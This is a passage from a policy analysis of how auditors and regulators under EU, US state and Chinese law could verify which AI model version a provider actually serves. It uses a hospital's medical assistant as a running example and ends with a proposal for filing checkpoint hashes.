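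Delay is a more serious problem for a provider that updates often. DeepSeek served eleven versions under one name in about two years. A full AAL-1 audit of each would cost very roughly $1.7 million to $3.4 million a year, and some versions might be replaced before the auditor finished. Brundage and colleagues instead propose checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would review a company's governance once or twice a year, examine major releases as they happen, and use automatic monitoring for settings that can change daily. For the hospital, automatically rerunning the March refusal tests could check a small change to the system prompt within hours, but people would need to review the April fine-tuning.

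A provider might still refuse to show some records. A financial auditor who can't get enough evidence has to say so in the audit opinion. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses without good reason. If the provider won't open its April records, the auditor should report that nobody outside the company can confirm what the assistant learned that month, and the hospital should treat the model as untested.

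## What the law requires and who checks it

If a company refuses to open its records, an auditor can only report the refusal, but a regulator with legal powers can demand the records and fine the company. The European Union, China and several US states now require AI companies to keep or publish information about their models. The companies write nearly all of this information themselves, and none of these laws requires a company to prove which weights it uses to answer customers.

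### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU's AI Act (2024) puts duties on the provider of any general-purpose model, such as a large language model, placed on the EU market. The provider is usually the company that developed the model, not one that only runs someone else's. Since 2 August 2025, developers have had to keep technical documentation on a new model's design, training, data and testing. Developers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, which enforces these rules within the European Commission, can ask to see the documentation. Companies that build the model into their own products get a shorter version, and the public gets neither.

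The Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) offers a voluntary way to meet these duties. Developers who sign it fill in a Model Documentation Form, update it when the model changes, and keep old versions of the form for ten years after the model's launch. The form includes an item for evidence of the model's authenticity, where available. The suggested evidence is a secure hash if the developer distributes the model's files, or the web address if the model is a hosted service. The address is almost useless for this purpose because a company can replace the weights without changing it.

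The form covers lineage better, since it asks for the name and version of any general-purpose model that the developer started from. The template for the public summary of training data, the only one of these records that anyone can read, asks for the same details. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than about a third of the computation that went into the original. By Lee Robinson's estimate, Cursor's training of Composer 2 went well past that threshold. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model on the EU market, Cursor would therefore have had to publicly name the model it started from.

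The rest of the summary names large public datasets, lists the most heavily scraped websites, and describes other sources only in general terms. It contains no hashes or filtering code, so 300 clinical documents with wrong doses would not show up. Under an explanatory clause in the Act, the AI Office is to monitor compliance with this duty without checking each work in the training data.

### The AI Office's powers

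The Commission could not enforce these duties for a year, until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists the powers that took effect then: the AI Office can demand documents and information, evaluate a model and obtain access to it, order corrective measures, and impose fines. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). They apply to misleading answers as well as to refusals.

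The power to evaluate matters most for identifying a model. The Act lets the Office, or independent experts it appoints, test a model through its API or by "further appropriate technical means", including access to source code. With only API access, the Office would face the same problems as any outside tester. Hashing the files on a running server would give it much better evidence. The Act doesn't explicitly mention weights, so a company might dispute a demand for them.

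The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that they went to more than thirty companies. Some questions concerned safety, and others went particularly to companies that had not published a training-data summary. It is easy to see when a summary is missing, but finding out that a published one is false would require access to the data.

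The Commission's threats go further than its inspections so far. In September a spokesman said that in extreme cases it could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026) also reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU. To enforce a recall of one version of a hosted model, officials would need a way to tell whether that version was still running.

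The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office accepts complaints from the public, reports from companies that build on a model, and confidential tips from whistleblowers.

### Logs for high-risk systems

The AI Act's strictest rules on records cover high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety parts of regulated products. These systems must record events automatically, and the logs must help investigators spot dangerous situations and substantial modifications. The supplier and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, so older entries may no longer exist.

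None of this applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law described in Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules. According to 高, stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028. The later date would probably apply to the hospital's assistant if it counts as a medical device that needs outside certification. Device law already requires manufacturers to involve their certifier in many significant changes, so for now it may protect the hospital better than the AI Act.

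Even when the rules apply, outsiders will check only some of these systems before sale. The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that the EU regime relies on the manufacturer's own declaration of conformity. National authorities can investigate afterwards, but several governments have been slow to set up these authorities. According to 高, only eight member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which authority would be their contact point.

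The duties that do apply include telling users when they are talking to an AI, but that rule does not require the service to say which one.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's main law on advanced models is *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is the risk that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

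A developer must also publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. The developer's own framework sets out how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and outside evaluators' part in them. A system card can serve as the report. The required contents do not include the parent model, a checkpoint identifier or a hash.

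Outsiders may not be able to tell whether the law applies to a model, because they can't measure how much computation went into training it. From January 2027, SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, aiming for ones that people other than the developer can verify (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A compute threshold can also miss capable models that were trained efficiently, an objection critics made to an earlier California bill (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

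A separate California law, AB 2013, covers training data and has no compute threshold. Since January 2026, developers of generative AI for public use have had to post documentation about their datasets, including the sources, the collection dates, and whether the data contain personal or copyrighted material. They must post it again before releasing a substantial modification, which can include fine-tuning. But the law sets no penalty and assigns no official to check the documentation. It also excludes a hospital's medical staff from its definition of the public, so a developer that sells an assistant only for doctors' use may not have to post this documentation.

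The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires nearly the same framework and reports as SB 53, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Large developers must also file a statement with the office listing their trading names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The office will therefore know who owns 5% of a privately held developer, but not which weights the developer serves. Unlike California, New York lets the office write rules that require developers to report more.

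### Penalties for false statements

California, New York and Illinois all forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from frontier models or about how the developer manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. All three laws exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An honest mistake like Anthropic's in 2025 would probably be exempt, even if it had concerned catastrophic risk.

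The maximum civil penalty in California is $1 million per violation. The legislature reduced it from the $10 million in an earlier draft, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the same figures for Illinois.

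These are small sums for companies of this size. If a false statement has a 10% chance of exposure, a $1 million penalty deters a company that cares only about money when the statement is worth less than

0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000.

The EU could fine a company with $20 billion in turnover up to $600 million for misleading the AI Office, but a lost reputation may cost the company far more.

The bans are also narrow. A provider that falsely told the hospital it was serving the March model would violate them only if the statement concerned catastrophic risk or the framework. They would not have covered Cursor's silence about Kimi or Meta's use of a special version of Llama 4 on LMArena. The hospital also could not sue under the New York or Illinois law, since both leave enforcement to the state and, as Wilson Sonsini notes, expressly rule out private lawsuits. The hospital would have to rely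 on its contract or on general laws against deception.

### Audits required by statute

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. These rules would have barred some of the arrangements that compromised auditors in finance, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

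The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can insist that the auditor read material on the developer's premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit section gives the attorney general access to the report "with redactions", so the auditor may know more than the state does.

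The audit checks whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework. A vague framework is easier to comply with than a demanding one, and a developer could pass without anyone comparing the model on its servers with the one it tested. But if the developer promised in its framework to deploy only checkpoints that had passed certain tests, an auditor would need evidence of which checkpoints were running. The access clause is probably broad enough for the auditor to obtain it. Illinois also requires developers to publish summaries in machine-readable form to make their claims easier to verify.

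Other states are preparing for audits without requiring them. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, describes three measures in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia's HB 797 requires a state commission to study how to license auditors. California's SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups to write standards for organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered auditors from offering audits. Neither California measure requires developers to hire an auditor, and the California State Senate calls the SB 813 framework voluntary.

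### Federal opposition to state laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at stopping states from regulating AI. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) says the order hit California hardest. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that it could lead to challenges to some state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration would need a court ruling or an act of Congress to overturn one.

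According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, a bipartisan draft bill in the House would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would stop states from making or enforcing laws aimed at model development for three years. If Congress passed it without an audit requirement, Illinois could lose its audits before the first one began. Illinois law lets developers comply with a federal standard instead, but only if that standard includes equivalent independent audits.

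### China, the UK and bills of materials

China's interim rules on generative AI services have applied since August 2023. A company whose public service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. The assessment covers the training data and samples of the model's answers, and much of it concerns illegal or politically forbidden content. Officials can inspect a service and require the company to explain the source, scale and type of its training data. Services must also display the filed model's name and filing number.

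That display gives Chinese users an official identifier for the model behind an app, which EU and US users have no general right to. The number identifies a filing, though, rather than a set of weights. An assistant that a hospital uses only internally would probably fall outside the rules. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) traces the differences between the EU, Chinese and US approaches to distinct cultural, political and economic perspectives. But under all three approaches, a company can change a model and keep its identifier.

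The UK has no comparable law. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed the "Manchester Compact", a set of international principles that would include independent checks on AI, human oversight, and disclosure of risks and incidents. Governments would still have to decide who does the checking and what the checkers may see.

Governments have mostly issued guidance on bills of materials. In 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries published a shared vision of what a bill of materials should do for AI, and the US agency CISA proposed adding a hash for each component to its minimum contents for ordinary software bills of materials. A hospital could make either binding on its provider by writing it into the contract.

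The company itself writes every record below except the Illinois audit report.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Record | Who may see it | Who can verify it | Link to the weights being served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU model documentation | In force | Design, training, data and tests | Authorities; part of it for companies building on the model | AI Office | A hash for released files, a web address for services |
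| EU training-data summary | In force | Main data sources, parent model | Anyone | AI Office, but not work by work | Version name |
| EU high-risk logs | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Automatic record of events | Supplier, user and authorities | National authorities, and certifiers for some products | No hash required |
| California SB 53 | In force | Framework and transparency report | Anyone, with redactions | Attorney general, through a lawsuit | None |
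| California AB 2013 | In force | Description of datasets | Anyone | Nobody named | None |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Framework, report and company statement | Mostly anyone | State office and attorney general | None |
| Illinois act | From January 2027, audits from 2028 | Framework, report and audit | Anyone, with redactions | Outside auditor | None required |
| China's filing rules | In force | Security assessment and filing | Regulator; the public sees a name and number | Regulator | Model name and filing number |

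### The hospital's assistant under these rules

Most of the changes between March and June would produce no public record. The March audit was voluntary under all of these laws. If the provider trained the assistant's model itself and signed the EU code, it would have to update its documentation form after the April fine-tuning and keep the earlier version. The AI Office could request both versions, but the hospital could not. If the provider had fine-tuned someone else's model, its April run would almost certainly fall far below the EU's one-third threshold, so the duties for general-purpose models would not apply to it.

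In California, the April change would require new dataset documentation only if the assistant were also available to the public. SB 53 would require a report only if the provider had trained a frontier model and judged the change substantial. That report would cover catastrophic risks but not whether the assistant still refused dangerous medical requests.

The May compression and the new system prompt are even less likely to be documented anywhere. For models with systemic risk, the EU code calls for signatories to tell the AI Office which versions are on the market and to provide the system prompt. The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of smaller models can change a system prompt without reporting it. The June router could bring in a second model with its own documentation, but none of these laws requires the provider to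 tell the hospital which model answered a particular question.

If a patient then died after bad advice, the three state laws would probably not require a report. Their "critical safety incidents" include deaths from stolen weights or loss of control, and harm on a catastrophic scale. A wrong dose recommended by a compressed model fits none of these. If the assistant were a medical device, device law might require a report of the death, and investigators would need the provider's log to learn which version was running.

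In December 2026, the AI Office is the only EU or US body in the table with an explicit power to evaluate the model. It could ask for the April records, compare them with its own findings, and penalise a false answer. But it has to choose among dozens of developers, so it is unlikely to start with one hospital's assistant.

### Disclosure or mandatory verification

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the hope that disclosure will supply the information future policy needs. These are good reasons to begin with disclosure, and requiring a document is also much cheaper than inspecting a company, which matters for smaller developers. SB 53 supports disclosure by protecting some employees who report violations.

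Penalties for false statements may make companies more guarded. A contribution to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that the safest response is to say nothing about catastrophic risk. The required reports limit how much a company can withhold, and the good-faith exemption protects reasonable mistakes. But the law can't make an employee answer an interviewer's question, and a cautious lawyer may well advise against answering.

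The more serious weakness of disclosure is that no penalty applies until somebody discovers a false statement. In November 2026 several civil-society groups wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing and test results. METR's experience supports them, since METR judged Anthropic's monitoring to be weaker after seeing evidence unavailable to the public.

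Mandatory audits have problems too. California is only now starting to write standards for them, and a registration rule could shrink an already small supply of auditors. A legislature that required a full audit before every update would delay urgent repairs and favour companies that can afford the fees. The auditors might also examine paperwork instead of the running service, because paperwork is easier to inspect.

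The case for a legal requirement is much stronger for narrow facts. A law could require a developer to file a dated commitment to each checkpoint before deployment, with hashes of its system prompt and settings, and to open the matching files to an inspector on demand. The filing would cost very little. New York's office might be able to require it under its existing power to add reporting rules. The filing would not show what was running on a given day, but an inspector at the server could check the files against it.
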